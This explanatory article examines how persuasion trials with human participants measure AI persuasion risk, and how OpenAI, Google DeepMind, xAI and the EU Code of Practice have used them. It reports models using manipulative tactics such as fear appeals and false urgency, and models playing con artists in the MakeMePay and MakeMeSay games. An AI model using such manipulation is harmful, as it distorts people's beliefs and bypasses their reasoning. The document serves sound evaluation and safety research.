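# How reliable are human-subject trials as evidence of AI persuasion risk?

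## How does a persuasion trial work, and how are its results expressed?

In a persuasion trial, researchers randomly assign people either to an AI system that tries to change their minds or to a comparison condition, then compare what the two groups believe or do. The AI system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it usually communicates with participants in writing.

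*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions the worries behind these trials, including disinformation, scams, and AI systems that persuade the people who audit them. AI developers and regulators therefore treat trial results as part of the evidence on how dangerous a model is. These results are reported as numbers, such as "5 points" or "an odds ratio of 1.4", which are easy to misread without knowing how a trial produces them.

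### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support charging drivers to enter city centres. This trial and its numbers are invented, but the design closely follows real trials.

The team recruits 400 adults through an online panel, a company that keeps a list of people willing to take part in paid studies. Each participant reads the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre" and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns 200 people to each of two groups, or arms. In one arm, participants talk for ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge. In the other, the baseline condition, they talk with a chatbot about cooking for the same length of time. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again, then receives a £1 bonus and may give any part of it to a clean-air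 charity.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four trials with roughly this design, using 6,923 people recruited through the panel company Prolific. In the first three, participants talked about British policy for a median of 14 minutes, without learning whether their partner was a human or a machine. In the fourth, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

Here is how the invented trial turns out:

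| | Chatbot arm | Baseline arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 | 200 |
| Mean first rating | 48 | 48 |
| Mean second rating | 55 | 50 |
| Participants above 50 at the end | 116 | 100 |
| Mean donation | 25p | 22p |

The chatbot arm rose by 7 points, and the baseline arm, whose participants heard nothing about cars, rose by 2. People may like an idea more when they consider it a second time, or the news that day may have been full of traffic jams. Whatever raised the baseline ratings presumably affected both arms, so the estimate of the chatbot's effect is the 5-point gap between the second ratings rather than the full 7.

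This subtraction supports a causal claim only because of the shuffle. If participants had picked their own arm, those who chose to argue about traffic with a machine would probably have differed from the rest in politics or patience, and those differences alone could have produced the gap. Because the shuffle assigns people without regard to any trait, measured or not, the arms differ at the start only by chance. Statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce, and a much larger gap suggests that the conversations had an effect. The shuffle does not make 400 panel members resemble the general public, however, and the comparison becomes less reliable if people quit one arm more often than the other.

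### How the baseline changes the question

The 5 points are the difference between the results of a persuasive chat and those of a chat about cooking. If the trial used another baseline, the same chatbot would get a different score because the trial would measure a different effect.

Comparing people who receive a persuasive message with people who receive none measures the whole effect of the attempt at persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes a propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues that used this baseline. In it, 24.4% of people who read nothing agreed with the propagandist's thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who read an article by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A baseline in which people chat with an AI about cooking is slightly stricter, since it also removes any effect of simply spending ten minutes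 with a chatbot.

Comparing a conversation with static text is a stricter test still, because it isolates what conversation adds to a written argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved ratings by 10.5 points relative to no persuasive conversation, but by only 3.6 points relative to a 200-word message from the same model. The experiments also measured the effect of a model update, finding the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

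A trial can also compare AI with human persuaders, and the result depends a good deal on which humans. In the first of the 2026 trials, the same AI arm moved opinion about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, 8.2 points more than ordinary panel members who served as persuaders, 5.6 more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters.

Even a baseline that sounds inert can persuade people, so a model that scores poorly against it may still change many minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, gave its baseline group cards to flip over, each with a one-sided argument. In the trials on health products, the cards were presented as focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive. The AI model, Gemini 3 Pro,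 looked weakest in those trials and did worse than the cards on one measure. The researchers acknowledge that the strength of the cards may explain part of this.

The right baseline for a safety decision depends on the concern. If the concern is that a model can change minds at all, the trial needs a control group that receives no persuasion. If it is that the model gives propagandists something new, the trial should compare the model with the human writers and older models already available to them.

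### Points, standard deviations and odds

The simplest way to state an effect size is in points on the rating scale. If the average rating is 55 in one group and 50 in the other, the effect is 5 points. Researchers often call these percentage points because the scale runs to 100, so a 5-point effect can be misread as meaning that 5% of people changed their minds. The effect is an average. Everyone might have moved by 5 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 50 and no one else moved.

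Points are also hard to compare across trials, because some researchers use a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers usually address this by dividing the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their mean. If the second ratings in the invented trial have a standard deviation of 25 points in each arm, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20 standard deviations. This can also distort comparisons, because the spread depends on the topic and on who took part. The same 5-point effect would be 0.14 standard deviations on a question that splits the public, if the standard deviation were 35, but 0.33 on a question where most people hold similar views, if it were 15. A reader who saw only the standardised figures would think one chatbot was more than twice as persuasive as the other.

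Yes-or-no outcomes, such as signing a petition, need a different measure. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023), a chapter of a standard handbook for reviewing medical trials, lists the odds ratio among the options. To calculate one here, the team can count anyone above 50 as a supporter of the charge. The odds of support are the number of supporters divided by the number of everyone else: 116 ÷ 84 = 1.38 in the chatbot arm and 100 ÷ 100 = 1 in the baseline arm. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.38. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The chatbot arm has only 16% more supporters than the baseline arm, though people often misread a ratio of 1.38 as 38% more. Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. One compares the odds of crossing the midpoint of the scale between participants who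 talked to the model and those who read the cards.

So a single shift in opinion appears as 5 points, as 0.20 standard deviations, as 8 percentage points more supporters, or as an odds ratio of 1.38. When a paper gives only the odds ratio, reviewers can estimate the standardised effect with a formula:

standardised effect ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

For 1.38, the formula gives 0.323 × 0.551 = 0.18. Multiplying by the standard deviation of 25 converts this to about 4.4 points, compared with the true figure of 5. The formula assumes that ratings follow a particular bell-shaped curve, but real ratings rarely do, and many people choose 0, 50 or 100. Conversions of this kind are accurate enough for a rough comparison, but not for deciding which of two similar effects is larger.

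### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

If the team repeated the trial with 400 different people, it would not get exactly 5 again. The standard error is the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the true effect that arises from chance in sampling. For the difference between two means it depends on the spread of the ratings and the size of each arm:

√(25² ÷ 200 + 25² ÷ 200) = 2.5 points

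This calculation ignores the first ratings, which contain useful information. Someone who starts at 80 will probably end near 80, so the first rating predicts much of the second, and an analysis can remove the predictable part. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for first ratings in their 2025 experiments to gain precision. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the leftover spread is 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points instead of 25, and the standard error drops to 1.5. Reaching that standard error without the first ratings would take about 1,100 participants instead of 400.

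A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For odds ratios, analysts calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio and convert its endpoints back. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data, in either direction, if the chatbot had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis were true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

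| Way of stating the result | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, second ratings only | 5.0 | 0.1 to 9.9 | 0.046 |
| Points, adjusted for first ratings | 5.0 | 2.1 to 7.9 | 0.0009 |
| Odds ratio for support | 1.38 | 0.93 to 2.05 | 0.11 |

All three rows describe the same 400 people. The last one misses significance because it discards information: when the team records only who is above 50, a move from 52 to 90 doesn't register. A team that chose among these rows after seeing the data could report either a significant result or a non-significant one, which is a good reason to commit to one analysis beforehand. The donation estimate is even less precise. The chatbot arm gave 3p more on average, but with a standard deviation of 40p the interval runs from about −5p to 11p, so the data are consistent with both a modest fall in giving and a substantial rise.

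The 95% confidence interval in the second row runs from 2.1 to 7.9 points. The 95% means that, over very many valid trials, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. It is not the probability that the true effect lies in this particular interval, which either contains it or does not, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If the assumptions hold, the team may say that effects between about 2 and 8 points fit the data better than effects outside that range. Under ideal conditions, an identical second trial has about an 83% chance, not 95%, of producing an estimate inside the first trial's interval.

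The p-value is misread even more badly. It is calculated on the assumption that the chatbot has no effect, so it can't also give the probability that this assumption is true. A p-value of 0.046 therefore doesn't mean there is a 4.6% chance that the chatbot has no effect. A p-value can also be small because another assumption is wrong. Greenland and colleagues stress that these assumptions include an honest choice of what to report, so a p-value chosen because it is small no longer has its usual meaning. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. The first two rows of the table have the same estimate of 5 points, but one p-value is about fifty times the other because the adjusted analysis is more precise.

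Training does not reliably prevent these mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and other professionals, and found misreadings in every group. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2% rejected all six. Officials who must act on a persuasion trial are unlikely to do much better unless someone explains what the numbers mean. People make similar mistakes about power, the chance that a trial of a given size detects an effect of a given size.

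### Persuasion, manipulation and what only people can show

These figures don't show how the chatbot got its 5 points. It may have cited sound studies of air quality, or it may have frightened people with invented ones. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour, and "manipulation" for the harmful part of it that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They also separate efficacy, how far people's beliefs or actions change relative to a baseline, from propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics. In their public-policy trials, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate used at least one of eight such tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency, in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal to argue for. Yet the trials found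 no significant difference in how many people the two versions influenced.

In that study, another language model did the counting, after the researchers had checked its judgments against human ones. Such automated tests are cheap, and a developer can run them on every new version of a model without recruiting anybody. They measure propensity but not efficacy, because a transcript doesn't show whether the reader changed their mind. Simulated readers are an unreliable substitute for real ones. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment by Doudkin and colleagues in which simulations of users predicted that personalised chatbots would considerably increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real participants showed no significant difference in behaviour. Asking real people how convincing a message seems doesn't measure efficacy either, since a reader can admire an argument without changing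 their opinion.

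## Which safety decisions have used these trials?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all published judgments on whether a model's persuasiveness makes it too dangerous to release. Some of these judgments rest on persuasion trials, and others on weaker evidence, such as people's ratings of how convincing an argument sounds, or games between two AI models. The companies released every model covered by these judgments.

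### OpenAI's four levels

In December 2023 OpenAI adopted the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a set of rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release or develop further (OpenAI, 2023). The framework tracked four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a polished podcast. OpenAI worried that a model could produce any content up to its own level of skill for almost nothing, so it defined each level of persuasion risk by the human persuasion that a model could match.

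| Level | Persuasive effect | What OpenAI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Release the model |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Release the model |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | Develop the model further, but not release it |
| Critical | Strong enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | Neither release the model nor develop it further |

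The right-hand column applies to a model's rating after OpenAI has added safeguards. Only the line between medium and high affected whether OpenAI could release a model, and trials were poorly suited to distinguishing those two levels. Researchers can hire people to write op-eds and compare their work with a chatbot's, but they can't put a country-wide change agent, a term the framework leaves undefined, into one arm of an experiment. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and attached no effect size to any of them.

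### Three "medium" ratings

OpenAI ran two studies of GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and speech. The text study measured how GPT-4o's articles and chatbots affected people's opinions on selected political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety report, reports that the AI was not more persuasive than the human articles overall, but it was in three of twelve instances. Using thresholds it had registered in advance, OpenAI concluded that text had "marginally crossed into medium risk".

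The card omits the number of participants in the text study and doesn't explain what counted as exceeding the human articles. If the AI only needed a higher average, three out of twelve is a weak result, because two equally persuasive sources would each win about six. If OpenAI required a statistically significant advantage at the usual 5% level, three is far more than the 0.3 or so expected by chance. The result could therefore come from a model that is weaker than professional writers or from one that clearly beats them on some topics.

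The voice study is better documented. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid influencing a close one, and measured shifts in hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human-recorded clips, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, GPT-4o's effects had shrunk to 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips. OpenAI rated voice low but GPT-4o medium overall, because a model's overall rating under its framework was the highest it received in any category, and text persuasion was the only category above low.

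OpenAI stopped measuring people's opinions for its next major models and asked people to judge persuasiveness instead. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) covers o1-preview and o1-mini, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI took posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. Evaluators read each post with a reply written by a human or a model, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these grades to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply would score above a randomly chosen human one. It estimated about 82% for the released version of o1-preview and 70% for o1-mini. In a separate test, people compared pairs of short political messages and preferred o1-preview's to GPT-4o's about 54% of the time.

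These are reasonable measures of writing quality, but they aren't persuasion trials, because the evaluators were grading arguments aimed at somebody else and OpenAI didn't ask whether the evaluators' own views had changed. The 3,000 gradings may also have come from fewer than 3,000 people, since one person can grade many replies.

The remaining evidence came from two games in which GPT-4o played the victim. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model. The released o1-preview received a payment in 11.6% of 1,000 games, compared with 25.8% for the version without safeguards, mainly because the released version often refused to play the con artist. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to trick another into saying a secret codeword without that model guessing the word. Both versions of o1-preview won about half of their games, compared with 26% for GPT-4o.

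OpenAI rated both o1 models medium for persuasion, saying they wrote about as persuasively as humans but didn't outperform top human writers. That may well be true, but the models were compared with forum replies, and winning four in five of those comparisons doesn't show how a model would do against the best writers, let alone a country-wide change agent. OpenAI called only scores above the 95th percentile "superhuman", and the 2023 framework has no rule connecting such percentiles to its risk levels.

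In its system card for deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes long reports, OpenAI again used 3,000 gradings and the two games. Replies by deep research and the other models in the comparison ranked between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human replies, and OpenAI again rated the risk medium. This time it also argued that anyone planning a mass campaign would probably choose a cheaper and less wordy model, because deep research was slow, expensive to run and subject to tight usage limits. Persuasion trials could not have tested this argument, because it concerns how people would use the product.

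In the same card, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach to these tests because real-world persuasion also depends on how content is personalised, distributed and presented to people over time. The influence operations it had detected on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a grader reading one forum reply doesn't experience.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

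On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools available in about 2021. Severe harm means thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI said that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria, and that many need solutions at the level of society.

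In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would still address persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. But it left persuasion off its new list of research categories, which are capabilities that don't yet qualify for tracking but for which OpenAI promises to develop better measurements. The list does include nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI also stopped tracking.

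OpenAI explained its decision by referring to its definition of severe harm. It did not cite weak statistics. Measurability is one of the five criteria, but OpenAI did not claim that persuasion had failed it, so the explanation doesn't show that the trials had disappointed the company.

Critics attacked the decision on other grounds too. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded an organisation that detects deepfakes, told *Fortune* that the decision was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a policy researcher, objected in the same article that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people under authoritarian governments.

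The argument paid too little attention to the definition of severe harm. In 2023, OpenAI justified its "high" level by the danger that a model could dramatically affect elections. Under the 2025 definition, a stolen election may not count as severe, because it could happen without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI narrowed the kinds of harm its framework covers without having published evidence that elections were safe from its models. Its view that society has to deal with persuasion has some merit, because testing one model before release does little about a campaign that runs for months across many platforms. That is a good reason to monitor misuse, but a weaker reason to stop measuring what the models can do.

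The 2025 revision also removed the "low" and "medium" levels for every risk, because they had played no operational part in OpenAI's work. The GPT-4o text study had placed the model just across the line between those two levels, so by OpenAI's account the most closely argued finding in its persuasion research had made no practical difference.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's equivalent of OpenAI's rules (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in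 identified high stakes contexts", and if additional severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

The 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* kept this wording and still labels the level "exploratory". It defines "additional" harm as harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The revision also created a lower tier of "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set these levels for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

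A trial can measure how much a model changes beliefs, but the framework leaves experts to judge whether the change is substantial, whether it would carry over to a high-stakes context, and whether severe harm would follow.

Because testing takes time and models keep improving, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical level. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next round of testing will reach the critical level. If a model crosses it, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, usually more safeguards. The company may instead move the threshold if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the critical level is still distant.

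A second rule applies when the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company then labels the model as such and adds safeguards accordingly. Google DeepMind followed this process with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It couldn't at first rule out that the model had reached the level, but later analysis established that it hadn't. The rule is sensible because it means an uninformative trial should lead to more caution rather than less.

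The main evidence on manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro was a 610-person trial that used flashcards as the baseline. The model did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold, but its report gives no number for that threshold, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The framework defines additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, which the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't measure. Each model in a series could improve on the last by too little for a trial to detect, while the total improvement over the flashcards became large.

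Google DeepMind also counted manipulative tactics in simulated and real conversations. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not the researchers instructed it to manipulate. This difference had little influence on the decision, because the company relies primarily on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the critical level, and it saw no sign that the extra tactics worked.

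The next assessment included an effect size. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change against a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and again places the model below the alert threshold. An odds ratio of 3.6 is large; if 20% of people in the baseline arm changed their beliefs, it would correspond to 47% in the chatbot arm. The card doesn't state how many people took part or what result would reach the threshold. The threshold may not be a single number, since the April 2026 framework allows alert thresholds to draw on expert assessments as well as test results.

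These results have supported further releases. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results to clear the model, because it had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas. The card mentioned additional testing only for cyberattacks. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the card for a set of translation and transcription models, relied on the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* relied on those of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had reached neither a tracked nor a critical level under the April 2026 framework. Skipping a trial makes sense when a model only transcribes speech, but for a general chatbot it means that any error in the original estimate carries over to later models.

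Google DeepMind has done more than its competitors to study manipulation in people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the evaluations behind the 10,101-person study by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation for how it tests its models, so outsiders can inspect the method, though not the threshold.

### xAI's codeword game

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, tests for manipulation without any human participants. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) names large-scale disinformation campaigns as the danger, and its only manipulation test is MakeMeSay, the codeword game that OpenAI had used. Grok 4.20 had 15 turns to make a version of Grok 3 Mini, a smaller xAI model, say the codeword. It succeeded in 8% of games, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI reasoned that the game is particularly simple and that Grok 4.20 plays it badly, so the model's powers of persuasion don't pose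 a significant risk.

This argument depends on skilled persuaders reliably winning the game, and OpenAI's deep research system card gives reason to doubt that they do. Deep research won only 24% of its MakeMeSay games, fewer than GPT-4o, while the smaller o3-mini won 62%. Yet human graders placed the replies of every model in that comparison between the 80th and 90th percentiles. Neither test measured whether people changed their minds. At least one of them must be a poor guide to persuasion, and a low MakeMeSay score may mean only that a model is bad at word games.

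### The EU Code of Practice

The decisions so far were voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives these companies a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

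The Code defines harmful manipulation more broadly than Google DeepMind does. Its definition covers using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. It also lists damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as possible consequences, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out.

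The Code requires evaluations of high scientific and technical rigour, meaning that they have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a persuasion trial, internal validity means that the conversations produced the measured effect, rather than a flaw in the design. External validity means that the result indicates what the model would do outside the test. Reproducibility means that other researchers could get the same result with the same methods. The Code lists studies with human participants among the available methods but doesn't require them for evaluating manipulation. It sets no minimum number of participants and no effect size at which a model becomes too persuasive. Signatories define their own risk levels and justify them to the EU's AI Office.

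OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Within months of dropping persuasion from its own framework, OpenAI had therefore committed to assessing harmful manipulation. A codeword game between two models probably would not meet the requirement of external validity unless the developer also showed that the scores predict effects on people.

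| Body and subject | Evidence | Participants | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4o System Card*, text | Effects on political opinions, compared with professional articles | Not stated | OpenAI's 2023 levels | Marginally medium |
| *GPT-4o System Card*, voice | Effects on party preferences, compared with human speakers | Over 3,800 | OpenAI's 2023 levels | Low |
| OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini | Ratings of arguments, choices between messages, two games between AI models | Not stated (3,000 gradings) | OpenAI's 2023 levels | Medium |
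| OpenAI, deep research | Ratings of arguments, two games between AI models | Not stated (3,000 gradings) | OpenAI's 2023 levels | Medium |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | No trial cited | None | Five criteria, including severe harm | Persuasion no longer tracked |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Trial against flashcards, counts of manipulative tactics | 610 | Alert threshold, no number given | Critical level not reached |
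| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Maximum odds ratio of 3.6 against a non-AI baseline | Not stated | Alert threshold, no number given | Critical level not reached |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Codeword game against another AI model | None | None stated | No significant risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Rigorous evaluations, with no set method for manipulation | No minimum | Set by each signatory | Signatories must assess harmful manipulation |

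## How many participants are enough, and what does "no significant difference" show?

Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 3 Pro partly because a trial showed no significant difference between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models may be equally persuasive, or the trial may have had too few participants to reveal a difference. We can't tell which from the p-value. It helps to know how large a difference the trial would probably have detected, which depends mainly on the number of people in each arm.

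### From an effect size to a number of people

Power is the probability that a trial gives a statistically significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Suppose the true effect is exactly 5 points in the invented trial where a chatbot argued for charging drivers, with 200 people per arm. If the team ignores the first ratings, the standard error is 2.5 points, so an estimate must exceed 1.96 × 2.5 = 4.9 points to be significant. Estimates from repeated trials would scatter around 5 points and nearly half would fall below 4.9, so the power is only 52%. If the team adjusts for the first ratings, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, the threshold falls to 2.9 points, and the power rises to 92%.

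Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors above zero. For 80% power, the true effect must lie 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The smallest true effect a trial would detect with 80% power, its minimum detectable effect, is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

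The next step is to express the standard error in terms of the number of participants. Let n be the number of people in each of two equal arms, and let R² be the share of the variance in second ratings that the first ratings explain. In units of the standard deviation, the standard error is √(2(1 − R²) ÷ n). Setting the effect size d equal to 2.8 of these and solving for n gives:

n per arm = 2 × 2.8² × (1 − R²) ÷ d² ≈ 15.7(1 − R²) ÷ d²

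| True effect, in standard deviations | People per arm, first ratings unused | People per arm, R² = 0.5 | People per arm, R² = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 197 | 142 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 785 | 566 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,140 | 2,261 |

The last column matches the invented trial, where the two ratings had a correlation of 0.8, so R² was 0.8² = 0.64. The formula assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's, which isn't true in some designs.

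### Why two models are harder to compare than one

The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

A trial large enough to show that a model persuades people can be far too small to show that its successor persuades them more. Suppose a model moves opinion by 0.2 standard deviations compared with a chat about cooking, and its successor moves it by 0.25. The successor is a quarter more persuasive, which a developer would surely want to know. Without first ratings, 393 people per arm are enough to show that the older model persuades people at all. Showing that the newer one is better takes 6,280, because the difference between them is only 0.05 standard deviations.

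Comparing two models through separate trials takes even more participants. If each model has its own baseline arm, the difference between the two effects includes sampling error from four arms instead of two. To match the precision of a direct comparison, researchers need twice as many arms and twice as many people in each, which is four times as many people in total.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) faced this kind of problem in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited Americans who held a common economic misconception, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and had them discuss it with ChatGPT for three rounds. Some participants first read a warning that the model was biased against their party. To test whether the warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, the researchers compared persuasive conversations with and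 without it.

They planned to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Based on their pilot data, a warning would produce that difference if it removed about a quarter of the chatbot's effect. They wanted 90% power, which raises the 15.7 in the formula to 21, and assumed an R² of 0.5. With these values, the formula gives 467 people per arm, but they aimed for 500 based on their simulations.

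The assumed R² was too high. In the finished trial, with 2,144 people in four arms, the statistical model explained only 15.6% of the variance. One likely reason is that the researchers admitted only people who already agreed with a misconception, so the first ratings had little room to vary. By the formula, the trial's power to detect a difference of 0.15 was about 76%, not 90%. The trial still detected an effect because the strongest warning reduced persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations, or 28%, which was more than the researchers had planned for.

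Researchers have to choose the target effect by judgment, because no formula can supply it. DiGiuseppe and Robison admit that they had no scientific justification for 0.15. They reasoned that a chatbot that lost a quarter of its effect would still be very persuasive, so smaller losses hardly mattered. In a safety trial, the target should be the smallest gain in persuasiveness that would change the decision. Choosing it means weighing the harm of missing a danger against the harm of a false alarm.

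Researchers who borrow a target effect size from an earlier study can end up with one that doesn't fit their question. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured how different kinds of training affected a small language model's persuasiveness. They took their target of 0.33 standard deviations from a trial that had compared a personalised GPT-4 with human persuaders, and calculated that they needed 146 people in each of five arms for 95% power. But that calculation was for a test of whether the five arms differed at all. With 146 people per arm, a comparison of two particular arms has only about 80% power to detect a difference of 0.33, and one further round of training may well add much less than that.

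### What the Gemini 3 Pro trial could have detected

Participants in the Gemini 3 Pro trial were British members of the Prolific panel. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a position and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read flashcards. Google DeepMind measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to sign a petition or donate to a cause.

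Google DeepMind's published numbers don't make clear how many people used each model. The company gives a total of 610 participants, but also lists 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 in the flashcard condition "for each model". Since 421 and 189 add up to 610, the 421 people may have been split between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, with about 210 each. This reading fits the stated total better. Alternatively, each model may have had 421 people of its own, which fits the words "for each model" better but would make 610 the total for one model rather than for the whole comparison. Even 210 might be too high, because the company tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro.

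The minimum detectable effect for a yes-or-no outcome also depends on how common the outcome is. The report on the 610-person trial doesn't give these rates, but the much larger study by Akbulut and colleagues is a reasonable substitute because Google DeepMind calls that study's evaluations the foundation for its testing of Gemini 3 Pro. In the study's public-policy trials, 40% of the people who talked to the version explicitly instructed to manipulate (481 of 1,193) were willing to sign a petition.

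If Gemini 2.5 Pro also persuaded 40% of people to sign, and each model had 210 participants, the standard error of the difference between the two models would be about 4.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable difference of 13.5 points, the smallest difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of finding significant. Gemini 3 Pro would have had to persuade about 54% of people to sign, rather than 40%, which is an odds ratio of 1.7. With 421 people per model, 50% would have been enough, an odds ratio of 1.5.

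The trial gave weaker evidence about beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as "flipped" if a person crossed the midpoint of the scale to the model's side, and as "strengthened" if a person who started neutral or on that side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. Each participant's starting position determined which measure they could count towards, so each measure used only about half of the sample. If the smaller trial followed the same rule, its 210 people per model would be split into about 116 for strengthened beliefs and 94 for flipped ones.

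| Outcome | Share of people, policy trials | Model's odds ratio against flashcards, policy trials | Detectable odds ratio between models, 210 people each | Detectable odds ratio between models, 421 people each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | 40% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Donation | 15% | 1.25 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Belief strengthened | 56% | 1.46 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 2.10 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

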